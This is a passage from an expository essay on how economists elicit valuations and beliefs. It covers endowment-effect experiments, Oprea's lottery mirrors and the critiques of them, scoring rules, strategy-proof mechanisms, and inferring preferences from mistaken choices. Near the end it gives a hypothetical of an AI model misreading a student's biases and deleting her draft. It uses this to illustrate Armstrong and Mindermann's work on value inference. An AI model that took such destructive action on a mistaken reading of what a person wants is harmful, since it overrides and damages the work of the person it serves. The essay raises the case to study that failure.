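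Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) examined the data from the practice lotteries that Plott and Zeiler had not reported in their article. Sellers had asked significantly more than buyers offered, under the same procedure and training. Isoni and his colleagues then ran their own experiment and again found no gap for mugs but a clear gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler replied that the lotteries were part of the training and that decisions people make while they are still learning a procedure are poor evidence of their valuations. This is a reasonable complaint about the original data, but if the training corrected misconceptions about the procedure, it should have corrected them for lotteries as well as mugs.

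Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) then repeated the mug experiment in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap: A Failed Replication of Plott and Zeiler* and found a gap for mugs too. Together, these results make it hard to say that training reliably removes the gap, even for mugs, the one good for which it had seemed to.

### What training might teach

Some critics accepted that the gap had disappeared in Plott and Zeiler's experiment but disputed the reason. Kahneman objects in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that participants learn from elaborate training what behaviour the experimenter considers appropriate, which is also the behaviour the experimenter's theory predicts. If someone spends half an hour explaining that you should work out an item's true value and state it, you may ignore your reluctance to part with the mug, whether or not that reluctance was a mistake.

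Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin offer a different reason in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). In their theory, people measure losses against what they expected to have, and owners usually expect to keep what they own. After many rounds of practice trading, a seller may expect that she will quite likely go home without the mug. Selling it then feels less like a loss, and the gap shrinks. The training has changed her expectations but not the form of her preferences.

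One reply to Kahneman is that paying people for truthful answers works only if they understand how the payment is determined. Telling a seller that she won't receive the price she names explains the rules without implying anything about what a mug is worth to her. The gap that remained for lotteries also counts somewhat against both objections. If people had learned what the experimenter wanted, or had come to expect to trade, that gap should have disappeared too. But the training also taught people that there is one true value to report, which is close to the claim in dispute.

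### A gap among people who understood

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015), in *Game form misconceptions are not necessary...*, avoided much of this problem by testing people's understanding instead of coaching them towards an answer. They analysed the decisions of 139 students in Zurich, each either a buyer or a seller. The students first traded a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs and then a box of chocolates whose shop price, 17 francs, they did not know.

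Participants saw a list of prices from 0 to 20 francs and decided on each row whether to trade at that price, rather than naming a price themselves. The resulting payoffs were shown beside each option. Participants then had to work out from their choices what they would end up with at each of the 21 prices and enter the answers. Anyone who got every entry right at the first attempt earned 2 extra francs, and nobody could continue until all their entries were correct.

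About 70% valued the card correctly, against 17% in Cason and Plott's first round. Part of this gap could come from the price list, which locates each answer only to within a franc. But when Bartling and colleagues applied a similar tolerance of 50 cents to Cason and Plott's data, the share of correct answers rose only to 23%. The list itself, or the payoffs shown beside each choice, seems to have helped a great deal.

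They counted people as sophisticated if they valued the card correctly and made no error at the first attempt in either set of payoff entries. This left 41 buyers and 40 sellers. Average prices in francs were as follows.

| Item and participants | Buyers | Sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card worth 8.50, everyone | 8.43 | 9.01 | 0.58 |
| Chocolates, everyone | 4.78 | 8.62 | 3.84 |
| Chocolates, sophisticated | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
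| Chocolates, all others | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

The gap for the card was small enough to be chance, but the gap for chocolates was statistically significant. Among people who showed that they understood the rules, the chocolate gap was still almost four-fifths as large as in the whole group. Misunderstanding may have widened it, since sellers who failed a test asked for more than sellers who understood the rules, though the difference was only marginally significant. But buyers who failed a test also offered slightly more than other buyers, and buyers with a first-price misconception, who expect to pay the price they name, would have offered less. Confused buyers and sellers both named prices closer to 10 francs, the middle of the list, which looks more like the drift in the BDM experiments than like a first-price misconception.

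The 2014 working paper had a bolder title, *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*. The published version claims only that misconceptions are not necessary for a gap, which is what the experiment supports. The experiment doesn't show that misconceptions played no part in earlier experiments, or that loss aversion caused the gap that remained. Bartling and colleagues leave that open. Their experiment removed misunderstanding of the rules but not uncertainty about the good. Although sellers knew exactly what the card was worth, they had to judge what the chocolates were worth to them. Someone unsure of that might offer little when buying and demand a lot when selling, as a precaution, even if owning the chocolates doesn't make her like them more.

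### Lotteries without risk

That uncertainty could also affect how people value lotteries. In a typical experiment, people pay more than the average payout for a 10% chance of $25 and less than the average payout for a 90% chance. With losses, the pattern reverses. Psychologists call this the *fourfold pattern*, and Kahneman and Tversky developed *prospect theory* to explain both it and loss aversion. Many economists read the theory as a description of what people want when they face risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked whether the pattern would persist without risk.

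He described a lottery as 100 boxes, of which 10 held $25 each and the rest were empty. The participant would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. He then showed the same boxes under another rule, which he calls a *deterministic mirror*. The participant would receive the total in all 100 boxes divided by 100, which is exactly $2.50. The mirror has an induced value, like the $2 card, but the participant has to work it out. Anyone who values it at $6 has made a mistake, whatever her attitude to risk.

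In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the order randomized. They overvalued the $2.50 mirror and undervalued the $22.50 one, as they did with the lotteries. Averaged over the tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though mirrors carried no real risk of losing money. If half of the boxes hold a $10 loss and half hold a gain, someone who accepts only if the gain is at least $15 is turning down mirrors that would pay her up to $2.50 for certain.

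People who deviated more in mirrors also tended to deviate more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 for errors in the direction of the pattern. If risk alone caused the pattern, participants should have shown it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Oprea concludes that the pattern is largely a set of mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He suggests that people decide early on not to evaluate the boxes carefully and settle for a rough impression, which would fit his finding that hasty and inconsistent participants showed the pattern more strongly.

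One of Oprea's results supports the constructed-preference view at least as well as it supports his own. Replacing the price list with the BDM procedure changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. If the form of the question affects these valuations more than whether the money is certain, they are a poor guide to any fixed attitude to risk. Oprea claims only that lottery valuations are unlikely to reveal such attitudes reliably, not that people lack them.

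### Was the test itself understood?

Oprea used mistakes about mirrors to argue that people misjudge lotteries. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reply that many of his participants did not understand the experiment. They reanalysed his data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and that these participants accounted for the similarity between how lotteries and mirrors were valued.

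Simonsohn reports on Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no comprehension errors, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Even in that group, 12.4% ranked the two chances the wrong way round.

Guesswork alone can create the fourfold pattern. Suppose the scale runs from zero to $25, 30% of people answer at random, and everyone else answers correctly. The random answers average $12.50, so the average valuation is $5.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $19.50 for the mirror worth $22.50. These averages look just like the pattern, even though nobody has misjudged anything in a consistent direction. Guesswork can also produce the correlation, because someone who guesses about mirrors will probably guess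 about lotteries too.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, average valuations of mirrors still deviate in the direction prospect theory predicts, and their correlation with lottery valuations remains about as strong. He adds that he designed the comprehension questions to train participants. The error rate fell sharply as they worked through the questions, so someone who got one wrong at the start may have understood the task by the end.

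The median shows that a typical careful participant valued mirrors correctly but still departed from the average payoff of a lottery, so difficulty with boxes doesn't explain the departure. The mean shows that the careful participants who made errors tended to err in the same direction, but random guesses would also lean that way. Nine-tenths of the scale lies above $2.50, and across the four amounts Oprea used for gains, a guess would fall on the side prospect theory predicts about 82% of the time. In his reply, Oprea reports that about 75% of deviations did. The shared direction of the errors is therefore weak evidence that people share a particular way of misjudging value.

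Oprea could also answer that risk makes a problem harder. He cites an experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which removing uncertainty reduced the rate of overbidding by 20 percentage points. Someone might value a mirror correctly and still make a mistake on the matching lottery, in which case the mirrors understate the mistakes. This is plausible, but it makes his account harder to test, because complexity can then explain both similarities and differences between mirrors and lotteries.

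Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, checked the elicitation by testing whether participants put a higher value on more money, which the comment presents as a test of behavioral incentive compatibility. In the riskless task, 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. About half would have done so if everyone had answered at random. Participants who passed the test gave valuations much closer to the correct ones, and Sohn attributes most of the original pattern to random choices by those who failed. But a mixture of guesses and correct answers should produce a failure rate of at most about half, so unless the excess is due to chance, some people may have misread the task in a consistent way.

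Simple choices between two options might resolve the question, because guessing can't produce the pattern as easily. But the two experiments of this kind had conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people choose between mirrors almost exactly as they choose between lotteries. Data Colada reports that George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences. In Wu's data, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Even so, only about half of them took the 10% lottery over its average value in cash, so the results did not fit prospect theory perfectly.

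Simonsohn and Oprea agree that noisy answers can look like the effect an experimenter is looking for, and that earlier researchers paid too little attention to this. It is still unclear how much of the older evidence this affects. Oprea's participants seem to have been far more confused than most, so their errors are a poor measure of the errors in other experiments.

Even if participants understood a mirror perfectly, their choices would show only how people behave with mirrors. Concluding that the same behaviour is a mistake in a lottery requires assuming that it has the same cause in both. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compare this inference, which they call pattern matching, with two other ways of identifying choices that people could improve. One is to look for specific misconceptions, as in the card and chocolate experiments, and the other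 is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. For risky choices, the three methods identify different choices as improvable and conflict on which risk attitudes are genuine. A researcher who discarded the "mistakes" and kept the rest would therefore attribute different preferences to the same people, depending on the method.

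## Can a procedure be designed so that people understand it?

If researchers can't agree on which choices were mistakes, they might do better to prevent them. Economists have usually justified a procedure by proving that an ideal respondent does best by telling the truth. The BDM procedure has such a proof, but most of the students with the $2 card still named the wrong price. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) argue that researchers should also try a procedure's incentives on real people, and they propose two tests.

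One test is to tell some people exactly how each answer affects their pay and withhold those details from others. If the incentives encourage truthful answers, the people who know the details should answer more truthfully.

The other test has people choose directly between the gambles that different offers produce. With a price limit of $4, asking $2 for the card gives a student an even chance of $2 or a price between $2 and $4. Asking $3 gives her three chances in four of $2 and one chance in four of a price between $3 and $4. If most people pick the first gamble, which is better, the students had trouble seeing which offer led to which gamble. A clearer account of the rules won't help if most people pick the worse one.

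Both tests are deliberately weak. A procedure could pass them and still collect many false answers.

### Paying people for their beliefs

Danz and colleagues applied their tests to the *binarized scoring rule*, which many economists considered the best available method. It asks people how likely they think something is and offers them a chance at a fixed prize for their answer. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of winning does best by answering honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

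Undergraduates in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen, along with the chance that the computer would pick the red one, such as 8 in 10. They then stated how likely the computer was to pick red and could win $8. The screen showed the correct answer, so the experimenters knew what a truthful participant would say, as with a $2 card.

A participant who states a probability *q* wins with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red and 1 − *q*² if it is blue. If the true chance of red is *π*, her overall chance of winning is

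1 − *π* + 2*πq* − *q*²

This is highest when *q* equals *π*, and an answer that is off by *d* lowers it by *d*². The table shows the case where the true chance is 80%.

| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the truth) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

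Saying 70% instead of 80% lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. But if the urn is blue, it raises her chance of winning from 36% to 51%. Someone who looks at the two middle columns without combining them could easily think this is a good trade.

The experimenters told every participant that the most accurate answer gave the best chance of the prize. They varied what else participants learned, with about 60 people in each group.

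| What participants learned about the payments | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% |
| A short description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% |
| The chances of winning for each answer, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% |
| The chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% |

The rule fails the test, since people who saw the incentives gave false reports, by lying or by mistake, nearly twice as often as people who didn't. Their false reports also leaned towards 50%. Seeing the incentives made almost no difference when the true chance was 50%, but it raised the rate of false reports from 20.3% to 52.8% when the true chance was anything else.

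The calculator helps show why. For the uneven chances, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports to trouble combining the two chances of winning. They attribute another 38% to the task itself, because these occur even without the figures. The remaining 37% come from some other feature of the incentives, possibly because participants want to do tolerably well whichever urn comes up. Participants' comments suggest both confusion and caution. One wrongly thought that 75% was the best chance on offer, and another said they stayed near 50% because they were averse to risk. But measured attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false reports.

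The right answer was on the screen in this comparison, so participants who knew nothing about the payments had little to do except copy it, and their accuracy doesn't show that the incentives motivated them. Danz and colleagues therefore also asked for beliefs that participants had to work out from balls drawn from the urn. People who saw the payment figures missed the correct probability by more than 15 points in 33% of cases, against 25–28% in most other groups. This difference is smaller than the one found when the answer was on the screen, but it is in the same direction.

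The rule failed the other test too. The experimenters had 162 people choose among the pairs of chances directly, without asking about their beliefs, and told them the probability that each half of the pair would count. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red half had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a pair that was more even than the best one, and about a fifth chose a more lopsided one. Explaining the link between answers and payments more clearly can't correct this, because these people saw the payments directly and still preferred worse ones.

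Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition in which men were more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants weren't shown the payment figures, the researchers found the same gap, about 15 percentage points after accounting for performance. When participants saw the figures, the gap shrank to 4 points, which could be chance. A researcher who explained the incentives in full would therefore have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

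Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They distinguish indirect tests, which look at behaviour within a procedure, from direct tests, which look at how people respond to its incentives, and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several methods online, including a version of the BDM procedure for beliefs. According to the research-centre blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither that procedure nor the binarized scoring rule was more accurate than asking people without paying them for accuracy. The binarized rule produced larger systematic errors, even among people who were good with numbers.

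### Practice, price lists and larger payments

Practice helped a little with the $2 card, where correct offers nearly doubled on the second try, but it did harm under the binarized scoring rule. Danz and colleagues gave one group no payment figures at the start but showed them after each round the chance of winning their answer had given them. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A participant who truthfully said 80% and then saw the blue urn learned that she had only a 36% chance of the prize, which looks like a penalty for honesty. Feedback of this kind shows results that depend partly on luck, so people can draw the wrong lesson from it.

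In a *price list*, like the one in the Zurich experiment with chocolates, participants make a separate choice at each price, and the experimenter carries out one of those choices. Each choice is between two outcomes they can see, so they don't have to work out why naming their true value is best. Most people in Zurich valued a card correctly this way, although the payoffs displayed beside each choice may have helped.

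A list also works as intended only if people treat each row as a separate decision. Drichoutis and colleagues cite experiments by Freeman and Mayraz in which people took more risks when a choice appeared in a list than when it appeared alone, even if they knew in advance which choice would count. Brown and Healy found that showing all the rows together may undermine the incentives, and that showing each row on its own screen, in random order, may restore those incentives. Separating and shuffling the rows would also make it harder for an unsure participant to settle on the middle of the list, as confused buyers and sellers in Zurich seemed to do.

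Drichoutis and colleagues found that people made more accurate offers for cards that were worth more, but a larger penalty for errors is unlikely to be the reason. For a given range of prices, a $1 error costs the seller the same on a $2 card as on a $5 card. Offers were also no less accurate when the payments were entirely hypothetical. People may take more care with larger sums, or their guesses may happen to fall closer to the values of those cards.

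High stakes don't guarantee truthful answers outside the laboratory either. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, cites studies of centralized admissions, where applicants rank the places they want. Some misreport their preferences, even though honest ranking is their best strategy and the result may matter a great deal to them.

### Telling people that the truth is best

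Experimenters can also skip the explanation and tell people that answering honestly is in their financial interest. In Danz and colleagues' study, the group that received only this assurance gave the most accurate answers, even though its members were less likely than other participants to say they understood how their pay would be calculated. They could ask for the details at the end, but only one of the 60 did.

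People who also saw the figures heard the same assurance and still gave false reports 41.5% of the time. The assurance seems to work when nothing on the screen appears to contradict it. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on it, because in an incentive-compatible procedure the incentives themselves are supposed to lead people to tell the truth. If respondents never learn what the incentives are, the researcher is relying on their trust and could perhaps have got the same answers without paying for accuracy.

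Danz and colleagues suggest asking people for less information. The original study of gender and competition asked people to guess their rank in a group of four and paid them $1 if they were right. A person can easily see that she should name the rank she thinks most likely. The researcher doesn't learn whether she was 40% or 90% sure, but an honest rough answer may be more useful than a precise one that has been distorted.

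### A bidder who doesn't have to imagine her rivals

Some procedures require less reasoning than others. Economists call a procedure *strategy-proof* if each participant has a *dominant* strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard. As Zhang sets it out, a strategy is *obviously dominant* if, whenever the participant has to choose, the worst outcome she could get by following it is at least as good as the best she could get by departing from it. A procedure is *obviously strategy-proof* if every participant has such a strategy, whatever her preferences.

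In a rising-price auction, a bidder can decide when to leave without thinking about what her rivals will do. The price climbs on a screen, and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave for good. The last one left buys the item at the price at which her last rival dropped out. Suppose the item is a mug worth $6 to a bidder, and she plans to stay until the price reaches $6. At $4, the worst this plan can bring her is a gain of zero, which is also what she would get by leaving now. At $6, leaving gives her zero, and staying longer can gain her at most zero.

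In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder writes down one bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a mug at $6. She gains nothing by bidding $8 instead of $6, because the two bids lead to different results only if the highest rival bid lies between them, and then winning costs her more than the mug is worth. But bidding $8 can look better if she compares its best outcome, winning against a rival bid of $1 for a gain of $5, with the worst outcome of bidding $6, which is losing and gaining nothing. To avoid this mistake, she has to notice that a bid of $6 would also have won against $1.

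The BDM procedure has the same weakness. A seller who asks $8 for a mug she values at $6 might sell it for $10, while the worst outcome of honestly asking $6 is that she keeps the mug. A clock could help here too. It would start at the highest price and fall, and she would press a button when she was no longer willing to sell. If the clock reached the hidden price first, she would sell at that price.

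Shengwu Li found that people played their best strategy more often in a rising-price auction than in a sealed one. But the two auctions differ in several ways, and Zhang reports a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that tested these differences separately. In one version, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This auction is no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed one, yet it removed about half of the difference in errors. Letting people bid as the price rose makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, but it removed only another 12%, which could be chance. Showing bidders when their rivals dropped out removed almost 40%.

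Zhang's explanation is that a clock draws attention to small steps. A bidder deciding whether to raise her bid from $6 to $7 has to think about only one narrow case, whereas comparing $6 with $20 involves many. This explanation isn't certain, because people might also learn from feedback as they watch the clock. Zhang has another reason to doubt that Shengwu Li's standard measures simplicity in general. If White has a winning strategy in chess, then chess is obviously strategy-proof for White, because following that strategy guarantees the best possible result, but this doesn't make chess easy for people.

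The standard is also hard to meet. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) notes that two common methods of assigning people to places, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, have no obviously strategy-proof version except in rare cases. Explaining these methods better may be more practical than redesigning them.

### Explaining the rules without giving advice

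Hospitals and school systems use *deferred acceptance* to assign applicants. Each applicant submits a ranking and applies first to her top choice, which provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the others. Rejected applicants try the next place on their lists, and this continues until no one is rejected. Since no acceptance is final until the end, an applicant loses nothing by putting an ambitious choice first. Many applicants don't realize this and move a safer choice up.

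*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested five explanations on 542 people. Each participant competed with three computerized players for four prizes worth different sums to the participant. After training, participants submitted rankings in ten paid rounds, then answered 18 questions about whether a different ranking could have earned them more.

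One group learned the full procedure and practised carrying it out. Another learned it as a *menu*, in which the other players' rankings determine which prizes you can get, and you receive the one you ranked highest among them. A third group heard only this outline, without learning how the computer works out which prizes are available. Your own ranking can't change the menu, so you can only lose by misstating your favourite. A fourth group learned a textbook definition of strategy-proofness in plain words, and the last learned almost nothing. None of the explanations advised people how to rank the prizes.

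| Explanation | Average score on the understanding test | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The full procedure | 56% | 56% |
| The full procedure as a menu | 58% | 50% |
| The textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| The outline of the menu | 71% | 59% |

Knowing how the procedure works did not help people see that honesty was best. In the group that learned the full procedure in the usual way, 76% calculated a complete assignment correctly on the first attempt. Yet more than half of that group then got all five practical questions wrong, answering as though they should adjust their rankings to the competition. The outline of the menu, which left out most of this detail, was more effective at teaching people that honesty was best.

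It changed their behaviour less than it changed their scores. The rate of honest ranking hardly varied with the score until the score passed about 75–80%, and above that level most people ranked honestly in 80–100% of rounds. This suggests that partly understanding the procedure does little to make people rank honestly. But people who score highly may differ from the others in many ways, so the pattern doesn't show that raising everyone's score to 80% would make them all rank honestly.

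### The wording of the answer

People can also misreport what they want because it is hard to express, even when they understand the incentives. In *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2025) assigned participants preferences over study programmes that combined an institution, a subject and a fee. They asked one group only to report these preferences and paid them for accuracy, so participants had nothing to gain by being strategic. Many still reported them wrongly, and errors increased as the preferences became more complex.

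They then used a procedure in which participants take turns to receive their favourite remaining programme. Some participants ranked all the programmes in advance. Others ranked features such as the institution or the fee, which seems easier. Ranking features did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, even when it suited the preferences participants had been given. Participants did best when they waited for their turn and picked one programme from those still available. This version is obviously strategy-proof and also spares participants from ranking programmes they will never be offered, so the result doesn't show how much each advantage helped.

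The wording of an answer can matter even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026), 159 participants played either as one of a pair of workers or as a third person, who earned more when the workers reported their skill correctly. The workers could do better at the third person's expense if both claimed to be experts whatever their skill. In some versions, a beginner never lost money by making this claim. In others, workers could decline to state their skill, and a beginner who claimed to be an expert lost money if the other worker declined. Some workers made the claim by typing "I am an expert", and others by typing "Option B". Workers were more truthful with the first wording, which made a false answer an explicit lie.

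This works through people's dislike of lying, which can be strong. Brown and colleagues cite a review of experiments with about 40,000 people who could earn more by misreporting a private result such as a die roll. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained. But this dislike helps only if a person knows the true answer. A student who asks $4 for a $2 card because she expects haggling probably doesn't think she is lying.

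### Whether a survey answer counts

Survey respondents are rarely paid according to their answers, but they may still care about the results. Economists call a survey *consequential* if respondents believe that their answers might affect a decision that matters to them. Suppose a town asks residents whether to restore a wetland by charging each household $50. A resident who thinks a yes makes both the project and the charge more likely has reason to say yes only if the wetland is worth at least $50 to her. If she believes the town will restore it with somebody else's money, she can say yes without expecting to pay. If she believes nobody will read the answers, she has no reason to prefer one answer to another.

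The form of the question matters too. Suppose the town asks what the wetland is worth to her, and she thinks the town will go ahead with it if the average answer exceeds $50. If she values it at $60, she has a reason to say $600, because that pushes up the average and she would still pay only $50. A yes-or-no question at a fixed price gives her no way to exaggerate.

Drichoutis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahles and colleagues in which a 10% or even a 1% chance of payment produced valuations that were statistically indistinguishable from those under certain payment, while hypothetical questions produced higher valuations. A small chance that the answer will count may therefore be enough to prevent overstatement. Drichoutis and colleagues did not find higher hypothetical valuations for cards with a fixed cash value. However, a respondent has little reason to overstate the value of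 a $2 card, while she may overstate the value of a wetland because she enjoys expressing support for it.

A survey is consequential if respondents believe their answers could affect the outcome, so a researcher can't tell whether it was consequential from its wording alone. Researchers can ask respondents afterwards what they believed, but respondents aren't paid to answer that question accurately either. Comparing the answers of those who believed with those who didn't can also mislead. In a town's survey about protecting wetlands, for example, people who trust the town to listen may also care more about wetlands. It would be better to randomly assign groups different odds that their answers will decide the matter, tell each group its true odds, and see whether their answers differ.

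### Learning the procedure or learning the answer

Kahneman's objection to Plott and Zeiler's training applies to many of these remedies. A participant who has been told that truthful answers are best may say "$2" for a $2 card without understanding why. This does no harm if the researcher only wants to value the card. But if the same lesson leads the participant to suppress her reluctance to sell a mug, the training has changed the answer it was supposed to uncover.

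Gonczarowski and colleagues avoid much of this problem by describing the rules without recommending a ranking, and by testing understanding separately from behaviour. During training, they still ask about common misconceptions and correct wrong answers, which could hint at what they expect. The modest effect they found on behaviour suggests that researchers who avoid teaching the answer may also be less successful at getting people to give it.

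Researchers could use a card of known value to test whether training teaches people how payments depend on offers or only to state the card's value. After teaching people the BDM procedure, they could change the rules and pay sellers the price they ask for. If the card is worth $2, an offer of $2 now earns no profit even if the card sells. People who understand the payments should ask for more, while those who learned only to state the card's value will stay at $2. Any offer above $2 would pass, so people wouldn't have to find the best price, which is hard to calculate. In the experiment by Bull and colleagues, some people treated the two sets of rules as the same even after a warning, so training that enabled people to tell them apart would have improved their understanding.

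A mug has no known value, so the researcher has to look at how prices respond to the instructions. She could teach everyone the payment rules, test their understanding on new examples, and only then advise a random half to state what the mug is truly worth to them. If the advice changes prices among people who had already passed the test, its effect goes beyond explaining the rules. If it doesn't, teaching the rules could still have changed how people feel about trading, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory allows. To check for that, she could give another group equally long practice in trading without explaining why stating their true value is in their interest. If that practice closes the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices just as well, better understanding of the rules was not what closed it.

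## Can preferences be recovered from choices that contain mistakes?

We can still learn what someone wants from a wrong answer if we know how she arrived at it. A seller with the first-price misconception, who expects to receive the price she names, should ask for *b* = (*v* + *M*)/2, where *v* is what the card is worth to her and *M* is the price limit, so *v* = 2*b* − *M*. If she asks for $3 when the limit is $4, the card is worth $2 to her, although an observer who takes her offer at face value would say $3. A second offer under a different limit can expose the mistake. When the limit rises to $6, she asks for $4, which again implies a value of $2, whereas a seller who understood the rules would ask for the same price both times.

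Collecting more offers doesn't remove the error. Suppose, for illustration, that 65% of sellers have this misconception and the rest are truthful. With a $2 card and a limit of $6, the average offer approaches 0.65 × $4 + 0.35 × $2 = $3.30 as the observer asks more people. Correcting everybody's offer is no better, because the formula turns a truthful $2 into minus $2 and the corrected average is 60 cents.

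The observer can do better by varying the limit. The average is $2.65 when the limit is $4 and $3.30 when it is $6. With two averages and two unknowns, she can solve for both the share of sellers who have the misconception (65%) and the value of the card ($2).

### Correcting the wrong mistake

That calculation works only if the observer knows which mistake the sellers made. Suppose she instead believes that some sellers tell the truth and others pick a price at random, averaging half the limit. She would then infer from the same two averages that 65% of sellers are guessing and that the card is worth $3.86, and both explanations would fit the averages perfectly.

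Individual offers would help to distinguish guessing from the first-price misconception, since guesses scatter over the whole range while misreadings cluster around $4. But real offers don't fit either pattern neatly. In Horlick and colleagues' experiment, the average offers for a $3 card rose with the limit almost in a straight line, as we would expect from either explanation. Correcting for the first-price misconception suggests that the card is worth about $2, while correcting for guessing suggests about $4.25. We know that both corrections are wrong only because the experimenters set the card's value.

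The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She probably underestimated the work. But an observer who thinks she gives too much weight to immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. An AI assistant acting on that conclusion could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

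### Three explanations for every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data would single out the right explanation. They model a person as two parts. A *reward function* gives a number to each act in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A *planner* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and misunderstandings. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

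Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which rules out any shortage of data. Even so, any reward function is compatible with what she does. The one-line proof is that for any reward function, we can imagine a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour we saw.

Consider a seller who always asks for the price halfway between $2 and the limit. Here are three explanations of her offers.

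- She wants to name exactly that price, for its own sake, and she always does what she wants.
- She hates naming that price more than any other, and she always does what she wants least.
- She wants nothing, and simply follows the rule.

All three predict the same offers at every limit, including limits that nobody has tried. None of them involves money or describes a very realistic person, but the offers fit them no worse than they fit the explanation we would naturally prefer, which is that she wants money and has misread the rules.

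Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, can't rule out the three strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits lets us reproduce the behaviour by running its planner on its reward function. A few more lines of code then turn that behaviour into any of the three strange explanations. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The second reverses both the reward and the planner. The third sets every reward to zero and has the planner repeat the behaviour. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

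We also can't use it to tell whether a person is pursuing her goals or working against them. Suppose she wants money and pursues it clumsily. If we reverse both her goal and the way she acts on it, she wants to lose money but clumsily works against that goal. Her behaviour is identical under both explanations, and the program for the second is hardly any longer.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the strange ones. A realistic account of a person's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

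A system that picks the wrong explanation could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure harm by *regret*, the gap between what a system achieves for a person and the most it could have achieved. They use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so the system can't rule that one out.

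The theorem matters even though nobody seriously believes that sellers try to lose money. We reject that explanation because of what we already believe about people, since the seller's offers give us no reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. They point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Asking the seller what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is also behaviour, and we learn from it only if we assume that she means what she says.

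The theorem shows that some assumption is needed but gives little indication of how strong it has to be. The very weak assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out the explanation that the seller hates money, but not to choose between $2 and $4.25 for a $3 card. Researchers have proposed several stronger assumptions. The seller who expects to receive her own price is a good test of them because she makes the same mistake every time.

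### Relying on choices that don't change

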